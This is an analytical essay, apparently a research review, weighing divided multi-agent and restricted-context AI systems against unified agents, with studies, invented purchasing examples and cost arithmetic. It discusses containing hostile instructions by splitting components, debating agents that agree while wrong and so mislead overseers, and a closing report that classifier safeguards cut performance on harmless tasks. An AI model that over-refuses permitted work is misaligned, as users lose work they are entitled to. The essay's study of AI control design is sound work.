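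One small test gives a reason to doubt Ngo's claim that the orchestrator would have to be very capable. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same developer on the web-search benchmark, and found that strong agents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, strong agents under a weak orchestrator beat a group of only strong models by 42% to 32%, though similar mixtures did worse with the other two developers' models. Searching the web is much simpler than directing a long project, so the test doesn't settle Ngo's larger claim.

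### Why a message can't add information

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do at least as well as groups. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context available to a single agent, and *M* the messages that agents in a group send each other.

The agents write *M* from *C*. They may shorten it, reword it or introduce random variation, but they learn about *Y* only through *C*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then says that

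*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the context the agents wrote it from.

The lowest achievable error rate is also never higher with the full context than with only the messages. Suppose a method predicts the answer from the messages and is wrong 20% of the time. Anyone with the full context could write the same messages, apply the same method and also be wrong 20% of the time. They might do better with a method that uses the context directly.

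For example, suppose the kitchenware company must decide whether a new contract should start in January or April. Both answers are equally likely before anyone reads the documents, and the end date in the existing contract determines which is correct. The documents therefore hold one bit of information about the answer. If the contract component leaves the end date out of its summary, the summary holds none, and a manager who reads only the summary can do no better than toss a coin. If the summary includes the end date, no relevant information is lost, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. The inequality shows that passing messages can't add information about the answer, but not that it must lose any.

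The argument assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside the context. An agent that searches company filings brings in new information, so the inequality wouldn't prevent it from helping another agent that hadn't seen them. The argument also assumes that the agent giving the final answer must rely on the messages. If it could consult the original documents, it would have the full context too.

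The theorem compares the best possible uses of *C* and *M*, so it also requires the single agent to use its context perfectly. A real model may overlook a clause on page 40 of a contract, and the part of the context it does use may then hold less information than a good set of messages. Tran and Kiela therefore predicted that groups of agents would catch up when a single agent used its context badly.

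Finally, the inequality doesn't account for the computation that reasoning takes. Two large numbers contain all the information needed to find their product, but multiplying them still takes work. A group of agents could outperform a single agent just by doing more thinking, so Tran and Kiela gave both the same thinking budget in their experiments.

### Results at equal thinking budgets

The questions came from two benchmarks and required a chain of facts, for example finding a person, then that person's birthplace, then something about the town. Four models answered them: Qwen3-30B, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Of the five kinds of group, the closest equivalent to a single agent had a planner that split the question into steps, agents that worked through them in order, and a final agent that combined the results. The other groups included debates and teams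 with specialised roles. The budgets, from 100 to 10,000 tokens, covered intermediate reasoning but not the prompts or final answers.

With 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents answered 41.8% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 37.9% for agents working in sequence and 38.8% for the best groups, which used debate. With 10,000 tokens, single agents scored 42.6% and sequential groups 38.7%, but teams with specialised roles scored 42.3%. How much accuracy was lost depended heavily on how the work was divided, and the best design lost almost none. Some groups did better than single agents. On the harder benchmark, with a budget of 5,000 tokens, debating copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. Groups also led on average at 100 tokens, but with so few tokens the models hardly reasoned.

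Single agents and groups had the same token limits but didn't always use the same number of tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, sequential groups wrote about twice as much reasoning as single agents and were still less accurate.

Tran and Kiela examined that model's answers to 1,175 questions. The single agent and the group were both right on 265 questions and both wrong on 714. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the group was right on 72. The groups explored more possibilities, which sometimes led them to an answer the single agent had missed, but they also drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final answer.

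One experiment tested the prediction about badly used context by damaging the text before Qwen3-30B read it. When 30% of the tokens were hidden or replaced with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead. At 70%, the sequential group did better. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences didn't reverse the result. The group's advantage seems to have come from coping with corrupted text, and a long or incomplete document wasn't enough to produce it. The test used one model and one benchmark, and none of the experiments gave the agents tools.

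### An audit of nine studies

Many claims about the value of groups are based on comparing several agents with one answer from a single agent. The group gets more attempts and can also communicate, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, November 2026) re-examined 516 group configurations from nine published studies in light of this problem.

Choi, Zhu and Li's results, which are part of the audit, illustrate this. A single answer was correct 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but the group would have been more accurate without the debate, because a majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, was correct 74.7% of the time.

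Across the nine studies, groups of agents beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also tested a single model allowed several attempts. In 53 of these, the group no longer led when the single model had several attempts, though most of those leads were small enough to be due to chance. On average, groups were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models given several attempts or a matched budget. In the two studies that matched budgets, the average difference was only 1.2 points.

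The audit is new and has a single author, and nobody has checked all the extracted figures by hand. Its nine studies include those of Kim and colleagues and Tran and Kiela, so it isn't independent of the other evidence. It uses only Kim and colleagues' results on software repair and command-line tasks, which leaves out financial analysis, where groups did best. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore says the average describes these studies, not the whole literature. The predicted range for a new study is wide. If a single model were right half the time, a group might be right 37% to 53% of the time.

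The paper also reports a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On 250 exam questions, five agents debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using 19,571 tokens per question. A majority vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% right with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. However, the debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that answered separately. This matters for safety because an overseer who took the debating agents' agreement as a sign of accuracy would often have been misled.

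Every agent in that test saw the whole question. A second test split the evidence, so it is the closest of these experiments to a system with restricted context. Five agents had to choose one of four candidates. All of them saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Six other criteria, which pointed to the right one, were spread among the agents so that each saw two. One agent with all the evidence chose correctly in 92.5% of 200 cases and used 777 tokens. Five agents with partial evidence discussed the choice and were right in 18.2% of cases, which is worse than random guessing, and they used 23,604 tokens.

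Discussion beat voting without discussion, which scored only 1.0% with nearly the same number of tokens. But the agents scored 24.8% when they received messages from unrelated cases instead of each other's, so there is no sign that the content of the discussion helped. The agents disclosed all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. A version of DeepSeek-R1 did even worse in a smaller trial. It was always right when it had all the evidence and never right when the evidence was split among agents. Private reasoning made up 94% of its text.

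These were small models working on an artificial puzzle with misleading shared evidence, so the size of the loss probably doesn't carry over to an ordinary office. The same problem could still occur there, because a fact that looks unimportant to the agent holding it may determine the answer when combined with another fact. For example, if three coins are tossed and the question is whether the number of heads is odd, an agent that has seen only two of them can only guess.

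### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from what the researchers held equal. In the exam experiment, five agents each gave a first answer, and together they made 15 calls to the model over three rounds. Each agent also reread the others' messages, so the debate used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. A researcher could fairly compare the debate with a vote among 5, 15 or 22 answers, and a group that beat a vote among 5 might lose to a vote among 22.

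Tran and Kiela counted only thinking tokens, which leaves out rereading that a company would have to pay for. Kim and colleagues limited iterations, and their groups seem to have used more tokens in total. Both comparisons therefore favour the groups, and dividing a task would probably cost a buyer more than the accuracy figures suggest. A buyer in a hurry might still value the groups more, because agents reading three filings at once could finish sooner.

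The tasks also differ. The financial agents could each bring new information into the group, whereas the agents answering chains of questions had no tools and could only rework what they already had. The information argument applies to the second kind of task but doesn't rule out a gain on the first. When every step depends on the last, as in Minecraft, a group can do little in parallel and still has the overhead of exchanging messages.

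### The supplier example

Buying cardboard boxes combines these kinds of work. Separate agents could read the three bids at the same time, as the financial agents read different sources, but choosing a supplier, placing the order and paying the deposit have to happen in sequence. In the invented figures used earlier, the unified agent already gets 95 out of 100 purchases right, so a group has little room to improve on it.

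If the divided system lost as much accuracy as the groups with an orchestrator did, it would get 94 purchases right at the loss rate for office tasks, 92 at the rate for software repairs, and 47 at the rate for Minecraft planning. Purchasing looks much more like the office tasks, but nobody has measured the loss for purchasing.

The cost of computing could matter more. If dividing the work tripled token use, each purchase would cost about €30 instead of €10, well above the €14 assumed earlier. Over 100 purchases, that would add €2,000, the cost of four botched purchases at €500 each. The unified agent botches only five, so dividing the work would have to prevent four of those to break even. The company would need another reason to divide the work, such as keeping a hostile instruction away from its bank account.

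It could also reduce the loss of information by choosing carefully where to divide the work. One component should read the bids and the contracts together to detect the clash of dates. The payment component needs only the approved supplier's name, the order number and the amount, which fit in a short message. The component that reads the bids would still be unable to make payments. But if a hostile line led it to recommend the wrong supplier, and that supplier was on the approved list, the payment component could not detect the mistake.

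## What happens when each agent sees only part of the information?

Limiting an agent's context can improve or harm its work. An agent that sees only what one small step requires has less to confuse it, and other agents can repeat the step with little compute to check the answer. These benefits matter most in long jobs, where even a tiny error rate can ruin the result.

### Small errors over many steps

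Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99.9% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the job. The chance that it gets 1,000 steps right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Several agents could instead attempt each step separately and vote. Under one rule, the system keeps collecting answers until one of them leads by two votes. Nearly always the first two answers agree and the voting stops there. Let *p* be the chance that a single answer is right and *k* the required lead. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer wins with probability

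*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 2, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps if the agents' errors are independent. All 1,000 steps succeed about 99.9% of the time. The system needs an average of 2.004 votes per step, so it makes about twice as many calls as a single agent. Longer jobs need only a slightly larger lead. Over a million steps, the system succeeds about 37% of the time with a lead of two and about 99.9% with a lead of three.

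### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this kind of voting in a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models working alone had managed five or six disks (at most 63 moves) before their success rate collapsed.

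MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each agent made one move. It received a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. An answer won when it led by three votes. The system also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

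The expected cost is approximately

*csk* / (*v*(2*p* − 1)),

where *c* is the cost of one answer, *s* the number of steps and *v* the share of answers that the system doesn't discard. The required lead *k* grows only with the logarithm of *s*, so doubling the length of the job slightly more than doubles the cost. Giving each agent more steps is much worse. If each agent made *m* moves and the votes had to match over the whole sequence, the cost of each vote that counted would rise by a further factor of 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹. With *p* = 0.999, that factor is 2.7 for 1,000 moves and about 22,000 for 10,000.

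This calculation is unfair to unified agents, which could also vote on every step while keeping the full history. Restricting the context makes voting practical, because each voter reads one position of the disks instead of a record of up to a million moves.

The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves, so the experiment tested whether agents could carry out a plan, not whether they could make one. They acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle too. They have begun to let agents divide a problem themselves, with promising results in multiplying large numbers. The puzzle also requires an agent to know nothing about the past except the position of the disks, whereas few business negotiations have a history that fits in a line of text.

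The errors also had to be largely independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two runs of the model never failed on the same step. But in the full puzzle, some steps were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced shared errors. Voting makes accuracy worse when a model is usually wrong about a step. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that chance further. In the purchasing system, five copies of the bid component might all misread the same ambiguous price.

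### Why long contexts cause mistakes

A model might do badly with a long input because it can't find the relevant passage, or because it reasons badly after finding it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by inserting irrelevant text between the facts of a short problem and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Blank space could also reduce accuracy, though the effect varied widely between models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 percentage points on the exam questions and GPT-4o lost one, while Gemini gained 6.2 points in mathematics.

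Those models are old, but newer ones have similar trouble. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents. The median model scored 10.4 percentage points lower when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though one model's score did not drop.

The size of the loss depends on what the model has to do with the context. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses. Recall means finding a stated fact. State tracking means working out the current situation from a series of changes, such as which cup hides a ball after hundreds of swaps. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many examples, such as how a particular chess player likes to move. Across 30 models, recall changed little between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, but performance on the other two fell by as much as 80%. At 512,000 tokens, leading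 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were still excellent at recall but often did no better than simple guessing strategies on three of the state-tracking tasks. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, which a working agent would probably use to keep track of the cups.

Preparing a model for long contexts may also reduce its performance. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares long-context and short-context versions of two families of fairly small models, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. A developer whose components need only short contexts might therefore get better results from models built for short contexts.

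These results are good news for restricted systems, especially where a short record of the current state can replace a long history. But a unified agent can shorten its own context too. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o copy out the relevant facts and then answer from the copy alone, which raised its score on a long-context benchmark by up to 4%. A unified agent can also go back to the original if the copy lacks something, which a component without access to the original can't do. The evidence that long contexts confuse models therefore supports giving agents little to read at a time more than it supports denying them access to the rest.

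### Replacing the history with a summary

Agents on long jobs already work without their full history, because the system replaces older parts of it with a summary, a process called compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that this is now routine, and that Anthropic recommends doing it at around 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. So a restricted system's rival is often an agent working partly from its own summaries. Experiments on compaction also show how well an agent can continue from a summary, as agents in a divided system must do constantly.

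Chen, Chen and colleagues (*CompAct-Bench*, 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts. For each task, they interrupted a successful run partway through and had another model summarise the history in about a tenth of its length. The agent then had to continue from only the original instructions and the summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across 12 summarising models, and 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5. These figures probably overstate the damage from summarising, because the agent could take no more actions than the original run had left, and even an agent with its full history might sometimes need more.

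Some summaries left out completed work, and the agent tended to repeat that work until it ran out of actions. Others presented a tentative finding as settled, which made the agent more likely to stop too early. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the summarising model adds its own plan and the agent later can't tell it from an established fact. Similarly, a manager reading "deliveries can start in January" couldn't tell if the bid component had merely assumed it. Recording the source of each statement would help both the manager and the next agent.

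Agents can lose track of their progress even when they could look up every fact again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 147 tasks in simulated phone and computer applications, whose data remained available throughout. Tighter limits on context still lowered the success rate and made results vary more between runs of the same task. The agent also attempted more actions that the applications rejected and repeated more of its earlier actions. At moderate limits, deleting the oldest entries worked at least as well as summarising them, perhaps because it left the most recent steps intact. At the tightest limit, the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with deletion.

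Better summaries can reduce these losses. Min and colleagues improved the instructions to the summarising model by testing which summaries led to fewer rejected and repeated actions. When they used the new instructions with a different model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, it solved more tasks overall than it did with its full history. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains the agent to write its own summaries and rewards it for completing the task. Bad summaries also cause problems during training. In one run that *T1* (2026) describes, a wrong setting made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30 as agents repeated finished work.

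### Delegating parts of a long job

An agent can also keep its context short by having other agents read for it. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to answer questions about long documents with at most 8,000 tokens in any one agent's context. An agent could read a stretch of the document or start a copy of itself with new instructions. When the order of the text didn't matter, the agents repeatedly split the document in half and combined the answers. When the order mattered, each agent read one stretch, updated a running record and passed it to the next agent.

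The instructions have to be written so that the agents' answers can be combined. One training question was how many sections contain more sentences with a proper name than without one. A section may begin in one agent's part of the text and end in another's, so each agent has to report both counts for every section it sees. If the agents reported only which count was larger, there would be no reliable way to combine their answers for a split section.

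Sandlund compared the trained model with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that received the whole document. The scores below are for a benchmark of questions about totals and comparisons across a document.

| Document length in tokens | Small model, 8,000 tokens per agent | GPT-5.4, whole document |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60.6 | 71.8 |
| 20,000 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| 40,000 | 53.5 | 60.0 |
| 80,000 | 56.1 | 53.9 |
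| 160,000 | 46.4 | 55.6 |
| 320,000 | 47.0 | 47.9 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model does as well as GPT-5.4 on documents of more than 40,000 tokens. This is roughly true at 80,000 and 320,000 tokens but not at 160,000, though with only 30 questions at each length, these differences could be due to chance. It is still a remarkable result for a small model. On a second benchmark, the small model's agents found individual facts perfectly at every length. But their score for identifying the most common words in a text fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000, because they combined their counts in a way that lost information.

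Delegation also seems to need training. Without it, several strong models used the same tools badly, and Claude Opus 4.6 started so many copies of itself that a 100-question test cost $300.

Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, tried delegation on 104 everyday tasks, such as revising a slide deck with material from the web. Their system divides a request into up to six subtasks. Each later subtask receives the results and files from earlier ones, but not the full record of how the agent produced them. A verifier then compares the finished product with the original request and can trigger repairs. The researchers tested the system with and without these two features, using the model GLM-5.2.

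| Version | Score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 77.1% | 27.6 minutes |
| Subtasks only | 80.4% | 38.1 minutes |
| Verifier only | 80.4% | 29.7 minutes |
| Both | 82.1% | 53.6 minutes |

Passing on only the results of each subtask didn't visibly reduce quality, though the full system took nearly twice as long as the version with neither subtasks nor a verifier. The verifier alone improved scores as much as the subtasks did, and added about two minutes instead of ten. These differences are small for 104 tasks, and an AI judge assigned the scores. The system compressed its context in 35 of the tasks, and those with more compression didn't score systematically lower. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because Zheng and colleagues didn't run the same tasks without compression.

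Both systems mainly limit how much an agent reads at once, rather than what it may read. Any of Sandlund's agents can open any part of the document, and the verifier in OneDayAgent has the original request and all the results. A developer who restricts context for safety would withhold some documents from some components entirely. These experiments therefore show that agents can work well with short contexts, but they don't measure the harm when an agent needs information it isn't allowed to fetch.

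### Work that needs accumulated knowledge

*Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay*, a short forum post, argues that people have an incentive to give models as much context as possible, because models can work more effectively when they know more about their surroundings. The argument is strongest where nobody can predict which information will matter.

Conflicts between distant facts are an example. Suppose the kitchenware company has 100 contracts and emails, any two of which might conflict, and divides them equally among ten agents. Only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs fall within a single agent's share, so the chance that some agent sees both sides of a given conflict is about 9%. To cover every pair, the company could sort the documents into ten groups and give each combination of two groups to a different agent. That would take 45 agents with 20 documents each, and every document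 would be read nine times instead of once. Extracting every date and obligation into a shared table would take much less work, but it would only reveal the kinds of conflict that somebody had thought of. Discussion might not help much, since the agents in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with split evidence rarely disclosed everything they knew.

A unified agent with all 100 documents has the information it needs, but it may still overlook the conflict. In one of the state-tracking tasks in *LEAPS*, a model reads a long series of changes to a program and has to find the two that are in the wrong order. Models generally do worse on the state-tracking tasks as the context grows. But the two changes are always next to each other, so this task doesn't show how well models connect facts that are far apart.

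Learning on the job also depends on accumulated knowledge. A purchasing manager may discover over several years that a supplier is always late in August. A component that starts each purchase afresh can't learn this, and in Drexler's scheme the components that check one another keep no memory between problems. In principle, a model with more examples should predict better. Yen and colleagues found some improvement as contexts grew to a moderate length, but at greater lengths performance fell and most models did not benefit from the extra examples. One open model, GPT-OSS-120B, inferred a rule from two examples and did not use the rest. A unified agent therefore has an advantage here in theory, but current models fail to realize much of it.

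### Persistent memory

A system can keep knowledge outside any agent's context and let agents read it when they need it. This is called persistent memory, and it may be notes, a database or the files an agent is working on.

The best evidence for the value of keeping partly finished work comes from the coding tasks in *CompAct-Bench*. Chen and colleagues interrupted an agent during a task and had it continue from a summary. As the interruption came later, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% in coding tasks but fell from 52.9% to 34.6% in web searches. One explanation is that the agent's progress on code remains in the files, while its search findings exist only in the history. To test this, they removed the summary as well, leaving the agent only the instructions and the partly finished files. After a late interruption, it still completed 71.9% of the coding tasks, compared with 15.6% when it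 restarted from the original files with the same number of actions left. The summary added a further 14 points, perhaps because files don't record why the agent rejected an alternative or what it planned to do next.

Zheng and colleagues kept their system's memory switched on in every version they compared, because without it the agent ran out of context or lost track of its progress and couldn't finish. In both studies the memory covered only a single job, so they don't show how much an agent would gain by remembering hundreds of earlier purchases, which is closer to what an experienced employee does.

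Shared memory can also undo a restriction. If every component can read everything the others have stored, the bid component regains access to the contracts. The company could instead keep a register of delivery dates that the contract component writes and the bid component reads. That would expose the clash over March without revealing the rest of the contract, as long as somebody had realised that the bid component would need delivery dates.

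### Which tasks suffer from limited context

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) attributes errors in long tasks to three sources: connections between parts that different agents read, confusion from the length of the input, and mistakes in combining the answers. Dividing the input reduces the confusion but exposes the system to the other two sources of error. If confusion grows faster than the length of the input and the parts have few connections, a weaker model that reads the input in pieces can beat a stronger one that reads it all at once.

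Limited context should therefore reduce performance only slightly when a short description of the present situation can replace the history. This is fully true of the Towers of Hanoi and partly true of programming, where the files hold most of the progress. It is much less true of a search, where a page that seems useless may become important an hour later. The loss also depends on whether someone can specify in advance what each agent needs. An agent can pay a deposit after reading a short message, but to choose the supplier it needs the bids and the delivery dates, which the company can provide once it knows that dates matter.

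Deciding whether to replace the old supplier at all is harder to divide among agents. The answer may depend on a favour the supplier did during a shortage, a remark in an email about its finances, and the manager's sense of which promises it keeps. Nobody could list these facts beforehand, and an agent that had read only a summary couldn't tell which ones were missing. An incomplete summary delays an agent that can return to the original records, but an agent without that permission will decide without the missing facts.

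## Are narrow systems too brittle for broad work?

A component can have every document it needs and still fail because the case is unlike any its developers prepared it for. Critics have made this complaint about narrow AI for decades. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. It applied if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists. In one evaluation, outside experts rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's own doctors. But the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that for a case of cholera, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before the two weeks were over, because people with cholera die from losing fluid and MYCIN had no rules about that. It also had no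 way to detect that the case lay outside its field, so nothing in its output would distinguish this bad advice from good advice.

A component that runs on a modern language model is better placed than MYCIN, because the model was trained on text about cholera, lawsuits and cardboard, whatever the component's job. The component is narrow because of its instructions, its extra training or a filter that blocks some requests. MYCIN therefore illustrates brittleness well but is weak evidence about how brittle today's narrow systems are.

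### Failures inside and between components

Suppose the kitchenware company uses AI to answer customers' messages, with separate components for refunds, deliveries and product questions. A customer writes that the handle came off a saucepan and the boiling water burned her daughter. The refund component detects a broken saucepan and offers a new one. The failure is inside the component, which treated an unfamiliar case as a familiar one. Better training might prevent it, and so might a rule that a person must handle any message mentioning an injury.

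Then a restaurant offers to wait a month for its order in return for a discount. The delivery component can change dates but not prices, and the refund component deals only with returned goods, so neither can handle the whole request even if both work as intended. If the orchestrator has to pick the closest match, as in Drexler's lookup, the delivery component may arrange the delay and ignore the discount. If components can refuse, they may keep passing the message between them. Improving the components won't help, because the problem is how the company divided the work. The company needs a default owner, most simply a person, for whatever no component accepts.

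A unified agent isn't divided into separate parts, so a message can't get lost between them. But it can still mistake the message about the burn for a refund request.

### Reasons for and against specialising

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers specialisation as a way to make powerful AI safer. Like Drexler, he thinks developers could cover a wide range of tasks using a different system for each. An AI that is very good at one kind of scientific research but can't hack, manipulate people or plan a war seems much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer.

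Specialists may also do better work. The torch, camera and speakers in an iPhone are worse than the best separate ones, because makers of separate devices can optimise them for a single purpose. Developers can probably shape an AI for one job much more thoroughly than an employer can shape a person.

But people carry the iPhone because one device is more convenient than five. Similarly, several specialised systems can cost more to build and store than one general system, and they can be hard to coordinate. Most people would rather have one assistant than separate ones for email, scheduling, travel and research. Employers value some workers, such as chief executives and researchers who know many fields, for their breadth. Manufacturers would rather not buy new robots each time they change a product.

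Only the factory example is strictly about brittleness. The others concern cost and coordination, problems a developer can often ease by spending more or designing better interfaces. A changing environment is harder to handle because it produces cases that nobody anticipated when building the specialist.

The success of foundation models suggests that training methods may also favour general systems. For jobs such as designing a railway system or running a company, there may be too little data to train a specialist directly. Carlsmith, like Ngo, suggests that the most efficient approach may be to train a general agent that learns new tasks quickly. He adds that such an agent could become specialised later, so the argument supports general training but doesn't settle how widely a developer should deploy the result.

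Carlsmith also doubts that specialisation always makes AI safe. A system that can only hack into computers and copy itself could still spread very widely, and a well-coordinated set of specialists can behave much like one general agent. Developers also have strong incentives to make their leading systems more capable, so a safety method that works only for limited systems may become obsolete. They might use those limited systems to devise a better method, but this might not work. Carlsmith doesn't estimate how large any of these effects are, and several of them depend on the task.

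### The case for bounded agents

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, argues that developers should deliberately limit their agents and combine them through interfaces that people can inspect. An agent is narrow if it can do well at only a small share of the goals one might set. The paper points out that a narrow agent can still be strong. A calculator is close to perfect at the arithmetic it supports but can't prove a theorem.

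Some advocates of bounded systems concede much of the brittleness objection. Open-ended research, complex strategy and work that combines several fields may be hard to divide, and an agent that is too specialised can fail when conditions change. They therefore think a bounded system should send such tasks to general agents or people, and that its narrow agents should be able to recognise when a task is beyond their competence.

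Their proposal for unfamiliar tasks resembles Drexler's services that build services. A flexible agent solves a new problem once, and developers turn the solution into a reusable skill for a narrow agent. They can then measure how often the skill succeeds, what it costs and how it fails. Specialists may also be easier to update. A general model trained on a stream of new skills tends to lose some of its old ones, whereas developers can train each specialist on its own data without affecting the others.

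Hyland and colleagues share Ngo's worry that the orchestrator could itself become a unified agent. They would therefore limit orchestrators to assigning tasks, have several check one another, and refer safety-critical choices to people. This limits the orchestrator's power, but it may also create more cases that no system is responsible for. An orchestrator needs some knowledge of injuries and the law to recognize that the case of the burned child involves more than a refund, and a narrow one may not have enough.

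They describe the drawback of their design as "reduced general capability per unit of compute" and consider it well worth accepting. They do not estimate the size of this reduction, and they leave the question of when bounded systems are the better choice to further research. Much therefore depends on whether agents can recognise the limits of their competence, as the design requires.

### What recognising a limit is worth

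Some invented figures show how much. Suppose 80% of the company's messages fall within the scope of its narrow system, which answers 98% of them correctly. If it hands the other 20% to people who are right 97% of the time, the share of correct answers is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 97.8%.

If it fails to recognise those messages and answers them itself, it might get only 40% right. The total is then

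0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 86.4%.

A general system that answers every message and is right 93% of the time scores between the narrow system's two results. The narrow system is equally narrow in both calculations, so the 11.4-point difference comes entirely from whether it recognises its limits. If it recognises them only some of the time, its score also falls between the two.

| Share of out-of-scope messages the narrow system recognises | Correct answers overall |
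|---|---|
| None | 86.4% |
| 50% | 92.1% |
| 58% | 93.0% |
| 90% | 96.7% |
| All | 97.8% |

With these figures, the narrow system must recognise about 58% of the unfamiliar messages to match the general one. If false alarms make it also hand over a tenth of the messages it could have answered, accuracy falls by less than 0.1 points, but people have to handle 28 messages in every 100 instead of 20.

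The comparison is unfair to the general system because that system could hand over messages to people too. Suppose it catches half of its mistakes and hands them over, along with three correct answers for each mistake caught. People then handle 14 messages in every 100, and about 96.1% of all messages are answered correctly. That is close to the narrow system's best result, with less human labour. A supporter of narrow systems therefore has to show that they are better at recognising their limits, or preferable for another reason, such as safety.

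Now suppose the company starts selling electric ovens, and the share of messages within the narrow system's scope falls from 80% to 60%. If it recognises every unfamiliar message, it still gets 97.6% right, but people have twice as many to answer. If it recognises none, it gets 74.8% right. With good recognition, brittleness leads to extra work for staff, which the company can see and plan for. That extra work may still be enough to lose the company customers to a cheaper rival.

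### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 hands some requests to other models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is available only to people and organisations vetted by Anthropic. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that look for risky requests about cybersecurity or biology. When they detect one, an older or less capable model usually answers instead, typically Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology.

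Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5.1 is restricted to a narrower range of tasks, so comparing them isolates the effect of that restriction unusually well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports both versions' results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, with an emphasis on fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 60.9% of attempts and Fable 5.1 in 55.8%, a loss of 5.1 percentage points.

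On its launch page, Anthropic attributed the gap to "the tasks on which our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) notes that the fields Anthropic lists for the benchmark don't include cybersecurity, and concludes that users lose performance on work the safeguards were never meant to affect. This is probably right for most of the gap, though the list describes the benchmark's emphasis and may not cover all 66 tasks. Handing a sixth of the tasks to a model half as likely to solve them would produce a loss of this size.

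Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly five points either way, and the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points. The loss was also measured with earlier safeguards. Anthropic says its newer cyber safeguards block about 60% fewer harmless requests by mistake. If the loss shrank in proportion, it would now be about two points.

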